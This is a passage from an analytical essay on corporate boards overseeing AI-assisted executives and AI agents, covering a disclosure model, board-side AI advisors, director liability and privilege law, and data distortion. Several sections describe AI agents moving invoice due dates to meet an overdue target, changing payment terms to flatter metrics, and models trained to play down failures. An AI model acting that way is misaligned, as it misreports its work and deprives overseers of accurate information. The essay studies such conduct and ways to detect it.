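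Some experiments also suggest that AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Ferreira and Li cite work by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which participants who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered far more questions, got them right less often, and became much more confident. This supports the idea that AI discourages people from asking for help, but the cause may be different. The chief executive in the model knows she has failed and hides it, whereas the participants seem to have stopped noticing that they didn't know. If chief executives are like the participants, a friendlier board would not get them to ask for help again, because they would not see that they needed it. A board-side advisor that challenged the analysis might do more good.

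The model predicts that where chief executives get better AI, boards will become less independent, and chief executives will lose their jobs less often and earn less. Data could contradict these predictions, but a fair test would have to isolate the chief executive's own use of AI, because AI in the rest of the company could change its profits and governance for other reasons.

### What the board's own AI changes

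Directors with AI can give better advice, which the model represents with β. Their knowledge is already perfect in the model, so the simplest interpretation is that AI speeds up their routine compliance work and leaves more time for the chief executive's problem. A β of 1.1 raises the expected value of the board's help from 0.60 to 0.66. The chief executive then has more reason to ask for help, and the board can be tougher, but π recovers only from 0.28 to 0.32.

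It is tempting to put in larger values. A β of about 1.53 would appear to bring π back to 0.50. But the formula holds only within a certain range, which depends on how much the company gains by replacing a chief executive who failed. That gain is

M = η(2/3 − 1/(2α)).

In the example without AI for the board, M is 0.067. The formula for π requires the ratio M/B to lie between 1 and (2α − η)/(1 − η − κ). When κ is 0.2 and α is 1, the ratio is 1.39 and the upper limit is 4, so the example is within the range. Shareholders do best with no monitoring if the ratio is below the range, because compensating for the risk of dismissal costs more than a better chief executive is worth, and with a board that is always tough if the ratio is above it.

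Better advice also changes M, because a weak chief executive does less harm when the board can solve more of the problems she can't. Recalculating M for the improved board, by replacing η with 1 − β(1 − η), puts it below B once β reaches about 1.19. At that point π is about 0.36, and beyond it the best π is zero, so in this example no improvement in the board's advice restores the original 0.50. This recalculation is an inference. Ferreira and Li put β into the conditions for asking and for effort but do not give this range. Zero monitoring is less alarming here than it sounds, since shareholders choose it only because the board's help has become so good.

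In practice, AI will probably improve for both sides at once. The paper measures the board's lead as an adviser by R = β(1 − η) − κ, and π can fall even when this lead stays the same. Suppose better models raise κ from 0.20 to 0.26 and the value of the board's help from 0.60 to 0.66. The lead is still 0.40, but π slips from 0.28 to 0.26, because a higher κ also lowers the bonus. The board's help would have to improve by 0.08 to match her 0.06, just to keep π where it was. In general, π rises only if

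R′/R > (α′(1 − κ) + κ′α) / (α(2α − 1 + κ)),

where a prime marks how fast each quantity grows as AI improves. AI has to favour the board by a clear margin, and the margin is larger if AI is also making the chief executive better at her own work.

Ferreira thinks this unlikely, noting in the ECGI post that chief executives work with AI every day while most independent directors are part-time. According to the paper, returns to AI may also diminish, in which case the board gains less because it starts out ahead. Boards could instead gain more, since few have approved an AI tool so far and most still have the easy improvements ahead of them. But these one-off gains would not keep pace with a chief executive whose AI improves every few months.

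The result that bears most directly on a board-side advisor concerns discovery. Suppose that, with probability λ, the board finds out for itself that there is a deal and whether the chief executive can assess it. One would expect this to make her more forthcoming, since the board may find out anyway. Her condition for asking becomes

β(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ (1 − λ)(κw + B) + λ(β(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B).

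The last term covers the case in which she keeps quiet and the board finds out. The directors then help with the deal and a tough board replaces her, just as if she had asked. Since the same payoff is on the left side, λ cancels out and the condition is unchanged. Similarly, if a customs service charged smugglers only the ordinary duty and no fine, a traveller who wanted to avoid the duty would have no reason to declare anything, however many bags the officers opened.

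Within the model, an advisor helps somewhat by saving directors time on routine papers, but not by uncovering what management left out. This reverses the ranking of the four levels of advisor, where access to source records made the crucial difference. The results differ because the model covers only companies where shareholders have already made the board lenient enough for the chief executive to tell it everything, so an advisor has nothing left to discover. Blue Bell was plainly not such a company. Where managers do hide things, uncovering them helps the board directly, whether or not it makes the managers more open.

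λ cannot be cancelled when it is 1, because that would mean dividing by 1 − λ, which is zero. A board that always finds out does not need the chief executive's cooperation, and in the example the profit formula then favours a board that is always tough, with a bonus of 0.055. The same is probably true when λ is slightly below 1, though this too is an inference from the equations. If this is right, a little more discovery does not make the chief executive more open, but nearly complete discovery lets the company stop relying on that openness.

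How well an AI advisor can inform a board depends on the kind of information. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that AI could finally enable boards to exercise informed, independent and accountable oversight. This is believable for information such as laboratory results or invoice dates, which are on file whatever the chief executive does. It is much harder to believe for information such as her doubts about an acquisition, which is the kind the model deals with.

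### Severance and evidence of withholding

A company could also promise the chief executive enough severance that she would lose little by admitting failure. The board could then be tough without discouraging her from being open. The August version of the paper shows that, without AI, a fully tough board is the best choice when M is larger than B and severance is unlimited. In the example, a severance payment of 0.024 on top of the usual bonus of 0.04 would be enough. Once she has an AI with κ = 0.2, the estimate by the same reasoning is about 0.035, though this extends the paper's result.

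Ferreira and Li rule this solution out by capping severance. In the United States the tax code penalises severance above roughly three times base salary, and the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote object to generous packages. They give another reason in an appendix. Large severance payments attract people who know they cannot do the job and take it to be dismissed, so a company has to limit the payment to keep them out. Still, severance is a simpler remedy than a more lenient board, and a company that gives its directors a powerful advisor might reconsider its severance terms at the same time.

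The paper allows one exception to the result about discovery. The chief executive would have more reason to speak up if the board could obtain verifiable evidence that she had withheld information and could write contracts that depended on that evidence. This would be like adding the fine to the customs example. The model excludes such contracts because the problems it covers are too complex to describe in a contract beforehand.

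Logs of AI use might weaken that objection. The paper does not discuss logs, so the rest of this argument is inference. Without describing the deal, a contract could say that if the chief executive asks an AI to take over an acquisition above a certain size, she must tell the board within a month or lose her bonus on it. Suppose the logs reveal a breach with probability v before the company pays the bonus. In her condition for asking the board, κ then shrinks to κ(1 − v), because she keeps the bonus only if she is not caught. In the example, π rises from 0.28 to 0.38 if the logs catch half of all breaches, and to the original 0.50 if they catch every one. On these numbers, catching half does more for monitoring than the 10% improvement in the board's advice.

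A chief executive could evade the rule by using her own phone, since the company's logs cover only the company's systems, and a strict rule would encourage her to do so. It would also be hard to tell concealment from ordinary work in the logs. A chief executive who uses AI to sharpen her own analysis leaves much the same record as one who has given up and wants the AI to decide, so a broad rule would punish the use that raises profit along with the one that lowers it. A lawyer would have to show that the chief executive knew she had failed, and prompts rarely contain evidence of that.

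Agents that work entirely through the company's systems are easier to cover. An advisor can compare what their logs contained on the day of a report with the report the board received. At the building-supplies distributor, this comparison would expose the moved due dates. It could count as verifiable evidence of withholding, provided the logs are complete and accurate and management did not choose which ones to hand over. But a contract also needs someone to penalise, and an agent does not receive a bonus that the company could cut.

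### When the managers are agents

The chief executive in the model is a person who fears for her job, and that job is "messy", meaning a bundle of tasks that nobody can separate and automate. Both assumptions may not hold if AI agents manage the company.

Proposition 4 of the paper relaxes the assumption about automation by supposing that an AI can find a deal with probability φ without any effort from the chief executive. While φ is small, monitoring becomes stronger. The company has to pay her more to do the work herself instead of secretly leaving it to the AI, and a larger bonus makes the board's help more valuable to her. Compared with the example without other AI, a φ of 0.1 raises the bonus from 0.040 to 0.044 and π from 0.50 to 0.54. Once φ is high enough, the company stops paying for effort that the AI makes unnecessary, and both the bonus and π fall to zero. Without a bonus, she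 gains nothing from the board's help, so even a slight risk of dismissal would stop her from sharing information with the board.

Ferreira and Li consider this case less realistic than the others, but it would be normal under agent management. Taken literally, the proposition predicts that directors will become completely unwilling to replace the human at the top just as that person stops doing much of the work. But π measures only the willingness to dismiss a person. A board supervising agents would rely mainly on replacing them, rewriting their instructions or switching them off, and the model covers none of these powers. What follows is therefore inference from the model, not a finding about real agents.

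An AI agent has no career to protect. If B is zero, the condition for asking the board reduces to β(1 − η)w ≥ κw, which holds whenever the board is the better adviser, however tough it is. Directors could then monitor as closely as they liked without losing any information. This fits Armour and Eidenmüller's view that automated processes do not lack fidelity, and it is the most hopeful reading of the model for a board-side advisor. But an agent may also have no bonus, and if w is zero too, both sides of the condition are zero and the agent has no incentive to report a problem or to hide it. Its behaviour then depends on the instructions and training that people choose to give it.

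Some of these people do have careers to protect. Suppose an operations director at the distributor persuaded the company to let agents manage credit, and her reputation depends on the project. She has a B of her own and a say in what the agents report. She can ask for a shorter board pack, or drop the table of unpaid invoices by age because nobody seems to read it, without ever ordering the agents to conceal anything. The original model applies to her with little change. If admitting a problem might end the project, she has a reason to let the agents work on it quietly first, and that reason gets stronger as the agents get better.

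Targets can have a similar effect even when nobody is worried about a job. The distributor's target for overdue invoices worked much like the bonus w, and a frank report to the board would have ended the practice used to meet it. Training could add to the problem, because developers commonly reward models for answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters prefer a report of success to an admission of failure, the model may learn to play down failures even though nobody intended it. Such an agent would behave as if asking for help would hurt it, although it has nothing to lose.

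A board with a level 4 advisor could check this for its own agents. The advisor could give many test copies of an agent the same bad result, telling half of them that the board will help fix the problem and the other half that the board will replace the system. It would then count how often each group reported the result. If the copies could not tell that they were in a test, equal rates would suggest that the agents behave as if B were zero, and the directors could then be tough without hearing less from them. A lower rate among the threatened copies would mean that the trade-off from 2007 also applies to software. The test would not show how the operations director, who still has a job to lose, would behave.

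## Who appoints the advisor, what it may see and what directors may rely on

The operations director at the building-supplies distributor could protect her project without tampering with the board's advisor. If she helped choose the supplier, or drew up the list of systems the advisor may read, she could leave out the agents' decision log and blame the cost of connecting it. An advisor is a check on management only if the right people hire and run it, and if the law lets directors see the information it needs and rely on its findings. Boards faced much of this problem decades ago, when the analysts proposed for them were human.

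### Earlier plans for board staff

Arthur Goldberg, a former justice of the US Supreme Court, was an outside director of the airline TWA, meaning he was not an employee. In 1972 he asked for a committee of outside directors to review the company's operations with its own experts, independent of management. The board refused, and he resigned. He argued for the idea in the *New York Times* that October. *Taming the Giant Corporation* (Nader, Green and Seligman, 1976) quotes his complaint that the typical board receives a recommendation that seems "monolithic", whereas a judge can make both sides argue.

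The book gives examples of how little information outside directors received. In a 1971 survey of 474 industrial firms, only 21% sent directors marketing data before meetings, and 11% sent no data at all. The board of Penn Central, then the largest American railroad, never saw a budget for capital spending. It approved new contracts for eight executives as a routine matter six hours before the company filed for bankruptcy in 1970.

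Opponents of board staff have mostly argued that it would create a second management. In their view, analysts paid to check executives will look for faults, and executives will then share less information, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. The composition of boards at the time was another problem for Goldberg's plan. According to *Taming the Giant Corporation*, the average board of the 100 largest industrial companies had about eight outsiders and between six and seven employees. Staff who answered to the whole board would have answered in large part to the people they were checking, which is presumably why he wanted a committee of outsiders.

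Over the following years, reformers focused on who sat on the board. Harold Williams, who became chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1977, complained that boards had become small societies in which "nobody wants to be the skunk at the picnic". According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Center for Audit Quality Gallery on Corporate Governance*, the SEC held hearings across the country and made companies disclose more about their directors' independence, but went no further after companies resisted. The American Law Institute began a project in 1978 to rethink corporate governance. Companies feared that its 1982 draft would create new liabilities for directors, and corporate lawyers and free-market academics weakened the proposals over the next decade. Boards eventually became mostly independent, but the independent directors still had no analysts.

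A typical mutual fund has no employees. An outside management company runs it, chooses its investments and writes most of the reports to its board. After trading scandals in the industry, the SEC adopted new governance conditions in 2004 for funds that use certain exemptions from the law. One condition required funds to authorise their independent directors to hire employees and retain the advisers and experts they need. Two others, which were disputed, required an independent chair and a board that was at least three-quarters independent. Two of the five commissioners dissented, the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal appeals court struck down both disputed conditions in 2006. The rule still requires funds to let independent directors hire staff, but directors do not have to do so, and most fund boards seem to have gone on hiring lawyers and consultants.

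Fund law offers a better model for management by AI agents than ordinary company law, because fund directors already oversee an outside company that runs nearly all of the fund's operations. When they review the management company's contract, they have a duty to request the information they reasonably need to evaluate it, and the management company has a duty to provide it. A board could put the same two duties into its contracts with the suppliers of management's agents, so that a supplier could not refuse to show the board's advisor the agents' logs on the grounds that they were confidential.

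The most developed plan for ordinary companies is Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon's *Board 3.0* (2019), which remains mostly a proposal. They argue that independent directors know too little, have too few resources and lack strong incentives. Their model is private-equity firms, which give the directors they place on company boards a team of analysts. Some directors of a public company would form a strategy committee with its own analysis office, and would receive much of their pay in long-term stock. This could divide the board into directors who know the company and directors who defer to them, and could involve the committee so deeply in planning that it ends up judging its own ideas.

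AI removes the easiest objection to all of these plans, which is cost, because a software subscription costs far less than an office of analysts. It does not answer the second-management objection, and it adds a problem Goldberg did not have. Human analysts know who hired them and notice if someone tells them not to look at something, whereas software will usually work within whatever limits its administrator sets.

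### Whoever selects and controls the system

The law professors Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche build a general argument on this difficulty in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020). They use "CorpTech" for technologies, including AI, that companies apply to their own governance. They think CorpTech enthusiasts commit the "nirvana fallacy", an economist's term for comparing a flawed real arrangement with a perfect imaginary one. They accept that the technology may be well programmed, but somebody still has to choose and control it, so they ask "is the human being that selects or controls the firm's tech conflicted?" If so, the conflict affects the technology too. They add that the problem may get worse in the short term, because people who trust a system they do not understand stop watching the managers behind it.

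Akshaya Kamalnath, also a law professor, is more hopeful. Kamalnath (2020), in *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence*, starts from two weaknesses of independent directors. They have too much to read in too little time, and they hesitate to challenge executives because they tend to belong to the same social circles. An AI system can read all the material, and it has no social ties to the executives, so it can raise an objection that everyone on the board would rather avoid. It may be most useful to a director who already has doubts, because she can cite its recommendation instead of opposing her colleagues on her own authority.

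These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Kamalnath is concerned with how directors handle information they already have, and Enriques and Zetzsche with who decides what the system does. But her first model is open to their objection, because management would enter the information it normally gives directors and the AI would find patterns in it. That is a level 1 advisor, which could not have shown the distributor's directors the moved due dates.

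In one of Kamalnath's examples, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce reportedly used an AI forecasting tool in his Monday meetings to check what his executives told him, and its output flagged one of them as needing attention. A board would like to check its chief executive in the same way. If the check worked at Salesforce, that was partly because the chief executive also controlled the tool. A board that has to ask the executives to set up the tool leaves control with the people it wants to check.

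Her other example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments. At an Indian hospital group, it took two minutes on a case that usually took a team of doctors a day or more, and it cited the studies behind each suggestion. IBM's internal documents later revealed that some of Watson's recommendations were "unsafe and incorrect". Kamalnath concludes that boards should use only systems that give reasons, so that directors can judge them. However, a director who wants to check an advisor's citation may need a ledger that management holds, whereas a doctor can look up a published study without needing permission.

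Suppose the distributor's finance director runs the purchase of the advisor. She compares three products and recommends the one that summarises board packs best, because the only product that reads ledgers would take four months to install. She may be sincere, but the advisor would check her figures, so she fails Enriques and Zetzsche's test. American law deals with this conflict for auditors by making a listed company's audit committee of independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing them. The committee can also hire other advisers and set what the company must pay them, so most listed companies in the United States could put a board-side advisor under independent control without any new law. Control of the budget matters as much as the appointment, because each connection to another system costs money and a fixed allowance can keep the advisor at level 1 or 2 indefinitely.

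System instructions, the standing text that sets how a model behaves, are easier to misuse because few people read them. An instruction to ignore discrepancies below £5 million would have hidden the £4.2 million that the distributor's agents moved out of the overdue figure, yet it looks reasonable at a company with £52.5 million of unpaid invoices. Directors should approve these instructions as they would an auditor's terms of engagement, and the system should record every change and who made it.

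An administrator who can edit the advisor's instructions may also be able to read the directors' questions. If that administrator works in management's technology department, executives will learn what the board suspects before the meeting and can prepare for it. Kamalnath wants a technology officer or committee to check the system regularly for bias but, citing Enriques and Zetzsche, warns that an officer close to top management might introduce management's bias or leave it in place. The board therefore needs its own specialist, who could be an outside contractor working a day or two a month.

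Management has good reason to want a way to switch the advisor off, since a system that can read every ledger is very attractive to hackers. But the advisor can't act as a check if management can take it offline the week before a board meeting on the pretext of maintenance. A compromise could draw on the rules for American mutual funds. Each fund must have a chief compliance officer, whose appointment, pay and removal require the approval of the board, including most of its independent directors. A company could similarly let its security staff disconnect the advisor in an emergency, provided that the chair of the audit committee was automatically notified within the hour and only the committee could end the advisor's contract.

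Independent control has a weakness too, because directors have conflicts of their own. A chair who fought to appoint the chief executive, or a director who worries about being sued over a warning she received, may prefer an advisor that finds nothing wrong. Kamalnath suggests that institutional investors should ask boards whether they use the AI's recommendations and take them seriously. Investors could also ask what the advisor can read and who can change it, and a company could answer both questions without revealing anything confidential.

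Enriques and Zetzsche's shorter *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020) recommends keeping the older, imperfect tools of corporate governance. It accepts that machines might solve the core problems once humans hand them control of companies, but adds that humans would then have "more pressing issues to worry about than corporate governance". Under agent management, people still choose the agents, set their targets and decide what they report, so the question about conflicted humans applies to both the agents and the advisor.

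### What directors may inspect

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation statute gives directors the right to examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position as directors. If the company refuses, a director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. The court has called this right "essentially unfettered", and directors have been able to bring a lawyer or accountant to help. There seems to be little reason to stop them from bringing software that does the same reading.

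The Section 220(d) right covers only part of what a level 3 advisor needs. Each director holds it separately and uses it to request records, so it does not obviously entitle one director to a permanent connection to the ledger. It also does not let a director make the company's agents rerun their decisions with altered facts, because the results would be records that do not yet exist. A majority of the board can simply order executives to provide both, so the right matters most to a director whose colleagues will not support her.

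Delaware amended the section in March 2025, mainly to limit what shareholders can demand. The section now defines "books and records" largely as formal documents such as minutes, board materials and annual accounts. Because the definition comes at the start of the section, a company that wanted to keep its agents' logs from a director might argue that the same limits apply to directors. The argument looks weak, because a director who can see only what the board has already received can hardly check that material. A careful board could avoid the dispute by passing a resolution that lists the systems its advisor may read, including the agents' logs, and requires the committee's consent to remove any of them.

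### What directors may rely on

Directors cannot personally verify everything in the records they see. Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects reliance on any other "person", if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

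An AI advisor fits none of these categories well. It is not an officer, employee or committee. A court could treat the supplier as the expert, since a company can be a legal person. But the supplier's expertise is in software, and it has probably never looked at the distributor's credit book. Suppliers also tend to disclaim responsibility for their products' output. A lawyer might call the stored briefing a company record, though that term more naturally means the ledgers and contracts the briefing describes. Delaware's courts do not appear to have settled the matter.

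Agent management also weakens the protection directors have when they rely on management's reports. The board can still rely on a finance director who presents a report drafted by an agent, but if there is no finance director and the agents send the report themselves, the board has no officer or employee to rely on. Directors could then lack the usual protection for relying on both the board pack and the advisor that checks it. The simplest remedy is to have a qualified person review each important finding and present it to the board under their own name. This costs money and causes delays, but it also gives directors someone to question.

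That person would have to do some real checking. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about the pay of a Disney executive, the Delaware Supreme Court listed what a shareholder could show to overcome directors' reliance on an expert. The shareholder could show that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, did not do so in good faith, or had no reasonable belief in the expert's competence on the matter. The shareholder could also show that the expert was selected carelessly and the directors were to blame, that the directors missed something so obvious that no advice could excuse it, or that the decision amounted to waste or fraud. A committee that had tested its advisor on board packs with planted omissions would have much better evidence of careful selection than one that bought the product because other boards had it.

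A director who loses the protection of section 141(e) is not automatically liable. Courts still defer to business decisions that directors make in good faith and with reasonable care, and most large Delaware companies have a charter provision that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. The provision does not cover bad faith, so directors can still owe damages for bad-faith failures of oversight.

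That duty grew slowly. *Taming the Giant Corporation* summarised the law in 1976 as "Directors have no duty to know." This rested on *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), in which the Delaware Supreme Court let directors trust management unless something made them suspicious, and did not require them to set up a system of watchfulness. The Court of Chancery reconsidered this in *Caremark* (1996), and the Supreme Court adopted the new approach ten years later. Directors now breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. Both breaches require bad faith, so shareholders seldom win, but the suit against Blue Bell's directors showed that a board can face liability if it has no way of hearing about the company's main risk.

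An advisor can help a board show that it tried to set up a reporting system, especially if it monitors the risks that could destroy the company and sends warnings directly to the directors. But a board that buys an advisor and never connects it to the records of those risks has done little more than Blue Bell's board did. Once an advisor reports that agents have been moving due dates, the directors can no longer say that nobody told them. If they then take no action, a shareholder can begin to build a case that they ignored a red flag. An advisor that sends 200 warnings a month adds to this risk, because directors will miss some, and it will be hard to show afterwards whether they overlooked the important one or decided to ignore it.

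### Reading in Australia

Australian law is stricter about what directors must read for themselves. In the leading case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the corporate regulator sued the directors of the Centro group, which owned shopping centres. They had approved accounts for 2007 that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of US$1.75 billion. The directors relied on the company's finance staff and its auditor, both of whom missed the errors. They also complained that the important information was lost in a huge board pack.

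Kamalnath cites that complaint as a reason to give directors AI that can pick out what matters. Justice Middleton, however, held that a board can control the information it receives, so directors who get too much should do something about it. They may rely on others for a great deal, but each director has to read and understand the financial statements and apply what he or she already knows about the company. The Centro directors knew about the debts from other papers but failed to notice that the accounts contradicted what they knew. The court later imposed no penalty on the non-executive directors beyond declaring that they had broken the law. It fined the former chief executive A$30,000 and banned the former finance chief from managing companies for two years.

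Even a level 1 advisor would have had a good chance of catching this, because the contradiction was within papers the board had received. AI could therefore have kept these directors out of court, but they would still have had to read the accounts themselves. Under Australia's Corporations Act, a director who relies on an employee, professional adviser or expert must also make an independent assessment of the information. Like Delaware's provision, this one was written with people in mind, so it is doubtful whether it covers reliance on software. A director who used an advisor to find the difficult pages and then read them would be fairly safe legally, but one who read only the summary would be repeating the Centro directors' defence, relying on software where they had relied on finance staff.

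### A template for independence

If the board has to choose its own advisor, it needs some way to judge whether a supplier is independent. It could use the six factors listed in the SEC's Rule 10C-1, adopted in 2012. The rule made stock exchanges require a listed company's compensation committee to weigh these factors before choosing an adviser. One concern is that a pay consultant who hopes to sell other services to management may hesitate to call the chief executive overpaid. The committee may still hire someone who does badly on all six factors, as long as it has considered them. The committee appoints, pays and oversees its advisers, and the company must provide the money.

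| Factor in Rule 10C-1 | What it would reveal about an AI supplier |
|---|---|
| Other services that the adviser's firm provides to the company | The supplier also sells management its agents |
| Fees from the company as a share of the firm's revenue | A small supplier cannot afford to lose the contract |
| The firm's policies for preventing conflicts of interest | Whether the sales staff who deal with management can see the board's account |
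| The adviser's business or personal relationships with committee members | A director has invested in the supplier |
| The adviser's shares in the company | The supplier would lose money if bad news came out |
| The adviser's or firm's business or personal relationships with executives | The chief executive sits on the supplier's board |

The list is a good start, and a board could adopt it now. But it assumes that an adviser's loyalty depends on money and personal ties, which leaves out most of what can go wrong with software. A supplier could satisfy all six factors even if an employee in the company's finance department has the administrator password. It could also rent its model from the provider that supplies management's agents, and the first factor would not cover this if that provider has no direct contract with the company.

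The revenue test can even give the wrong result. Under it, a firm counts as safer if the company's fees are a tiny part of the firm's income. The fees will always be a tiny part of a large AI provider's income, but the company may be unable to operate for a day without that provider's systems. An executive who depends on a supplier that heavily will not want the board to quarrel with it.

An AI advisor can also change more abruptly than a consultant, because its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight. A committee that used the rule as a template would also need to ask who can change the system, read its logs or cut off its data, and ask again after each major update. The supplier should have to announce these updates in advance so that the committee can repeat its tests before relying on the new version.

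### Private questions and stored records

Directors need a place to ask questions they would not yet ask in front of management. A new director may not know what "days' sales owed" means and be embarrassed to say so. Another may suspect that the chief executive is hiding something and want to check before accusing anyone. If executives can read the questions, the new director will stay ignorant and the suspicious one will probably keep quiet. But a private channel leaves a written record of what each director asked and when, which people outside the company may eventually obtain.

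A director's conversations with a chatbot may not be confidential, though many directors assume they are. In *United States v. Heppner*, Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to work on his defence and then passed the results to his lawyers. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held in February 2026 that the documents were not protected by legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of court. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the terms of the service gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff left open the possibility of a different answer if they had.

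The law is not uniform. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. That decision concerned a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, and it treated the chatbot as a tool rather than a third person to whom she had disclosed anything. It would help a director who was already preparing for litigation much more than one who asked an ordinary question about invoices a year before anyone thought of suing.

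Neither case involved a board that had bought a secure system under a contract forbidding the supplier to read or reuse its data. Such a contract strengthens the argument for confidentiality, but it does not turn a business question into legal advice. If directors want legal advice about possible misconduct, the company's or committee's lawyer should direct the work and use the advisor as a tool. Routine questions will usually not be privileged, however the company labels them, and a court can order the company to disclose them if they are relevant to a lawsuit.

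Logs can also be disclosed in a dispute that doesn't involve the company. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. The preservation order exempted business customers on certain contracts, but not a director who had pasted a board pack into a personal account. Removing names would not necessarily disguise an unannounced acquisition.

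Where the advisor runs can also affect privilege. In a 2020 decision in the WeWork litigation, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the investment group SoftBank could not claim privilege over emails that people working on its behalf had sent through accounts at Sprint, a telephone company it controlled. Sprint had told users in its policy to expect no privacy. By the same reasoning, a committee that consults its lawyers through an advisor on management's servers may be unable to claim privilege if the technology department is allowed to inspect everything on them.

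The chief executive is usually also a director, which creates a further difficulty. Section 220(d) makes no exception for directors who are executives, so the chief executive could ask to inspect the advisor's files. Delaware's courts have also held that a company generally cannot use privilege to withhold from a director legal advice the board received during that director's term. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery described three exceptions. The directors can agree to limits in advance, the board can openly form a special committee with its own lawyers, or the director and the company can become so plainly hostile that the director no longer expects to share the board's lawyers. A board that wants to keep its questions private from the chief executive should therefore place the advisor under a committee of independent directors from the start, because forming the committee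 after suspicion arises will alert the chief executive.

Shareholders can see some of this material without filing a full lawsuit. The 2025 definition of books and records includes materials that the board received in connection with its decisions, so a shareholder with a proper purpose could probably obtain the advisor's briefing. A director's individual questions are harder to obtain at that stage, but they could be disclosed once a suit is under way. Suppose a director of the distributor typed "have we been extending due dates to hit the target?" in March, was told yes, and said nothing at the April meeting. Her question would be among the most damaging documents in the case, whereas it would help to defend her if she had raised the answer in April and the minutes recorded the board's response.

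A company can usually set a short retention period and apply it routinely, but it has to stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects litigation, and a sudden purge at that point looks like a cover-up. Some lawyers will advise boards to delete everything quickly, but this also destroys evidence that a careful director would want. A board could keep the briefings, the sources they cite and its response for as long as it keeps the minutes, and delete exploratory questions after a fixed period unless a lawyer orders otherwise. Directors should know that period before they type anything. If they believe that every half-formed question will be kept for ever, they will go back to telephoning one another and ask the advisor only the questions they don't mind management seeing.

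## When the advisor reads data that management's systems produced

Almost everything the advisor reads comes from systems that management's agents operate, even if the distributor's independent directors have chosen the advisor themselves, connected it to the ledger and kept executives away from its settings. The agents issue the invoices, set the payment terms, log their own decisions and draft the board pack. An advisor that compares the pack with the ledger is therefore comparing two products of the same systems.

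Four kinds of distortion can go undetected in that comparison. Management or its agents can leave something out, change what a measure means, or write text to suit a machine reader. The advisor may also have learned from management's past reports what a normal quarter looks like. A more capable model will read the material better, but often the fact it needs is not there.

### Longer payment terms

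In the earlier example, the agents moved the due dates of invoices they had already sent. Now suppose they leave old invoices alone and start selling on 60-day terms instead of 30-day terms. The board pack counts an invoice as overdue if it is still unpaid 30 days after its due date. By that rule, overdue invoices fall from 8% of what customers owe to 3%, and management presents the fall as a success for the credit agents.

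An advisor with only the pack would probably agree. The definition of "overdue" has the same wording as last year. The financial pages give working capital as a single total, which combines what customers owe, stock, and what the company owes its suppliers. That total has hardly moved, because the purchasing agents have been paying suppliers later.

The ledger has the date of every invoice and every payment, so an advisor that can read it can measure how long customers take to pay without using due dates. Customers used to pay after 41 days on average and now take 58. At sales of £1 million a day, the company is lending them £17 million more than it did a year ago. The advisor can also undo the change of definition by counting invoices as overdue 60 days after their date in both years, as the old terms did, instead of the 90 days the new terms allow.

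| | A year ago | Now | Where the advisor finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue as reported | £3.3m (8%) | £1.7m (3%) | Board pack |
| Usual payment terms | 30 days | 60 days | Ledger |
| Average time to payment | 41 days | 58 days | Ledger |
| Owed by customers | £41m | £58m | Ledger |
| Unpaid 60 days after invoice date | £3.3m (8%) | £9.3m (16%) | Ledger |
| Time to payment where terms stayed at 30 days | 41 days | 46 days | Ledger |

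Telling the directors that the true figure is 16% would be a mistake, because 16% makes customers look too weak, just as 3% makes them look too healthy. Customers who have 60 days to pay will mostly use them, so an invoice that is 70 days old, once a bad sign, may now mean only that the customer is ten days late. A fairer test uses customers whose terms did not change. In the example, contracts fix 30-day terms for a tenth of sales, and those customers now take five days longer to pay. They may not be typical, but their slower payment is the best evidence in the ledger that contractors are short of cash.

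No record in this example is false, so an advisor that searches for errors or contradictions would find none, even with a better model. It would catch the problem more reliably if, each quarter, it recalculated every headline measure using the definitions and terms from a year earlier and reported both versions. Companies often have good reasons to change a definition, so many of the differences would be harmless, but management would have to explain each one.

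### What directors can infer from a gap

Omission is harder to detect than a changed definition. If a healthy company and a troubled one could send their boards the same pack, no model can identify which company sent it from the pack alone. Economists have worked out when a reader can still learn something from what is missing.

Directors can get full disclosure without any power to inspect if they assume the worst when a manager withholds a report that he cannot forge. This result comes from two papers published in 1981, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. Suppose a manager has a report that scores some part of the business between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and can either show it to the directors or keep quiet. If the directors treated silence as an average score of 50, every manager with a score above 50 would show the report. Silence would then mean a score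 between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so managers with scores above 25 would show theirs too. The argument repeats until only a manager with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing his report.

This plainly didn't happen at Blue Bell, and one likely reason is that the directors did not know there were any laboratory results to ask for. Ronald Dye analysed that situation in 1985. In his model the manager has a report only with probability p, and a manager without one cannot prove it. Silence may now come from a manager with bad news or from one with no news, and directors who always assumed the worst would be unfair to the second. So they give some benefit of the doubt, and the manager with bad news gets it as well. He discloses only scores above a threshold t, which equals the score that directors infer from silence:

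t = [50(1 − p) + p(t/100)(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p(t/100)].

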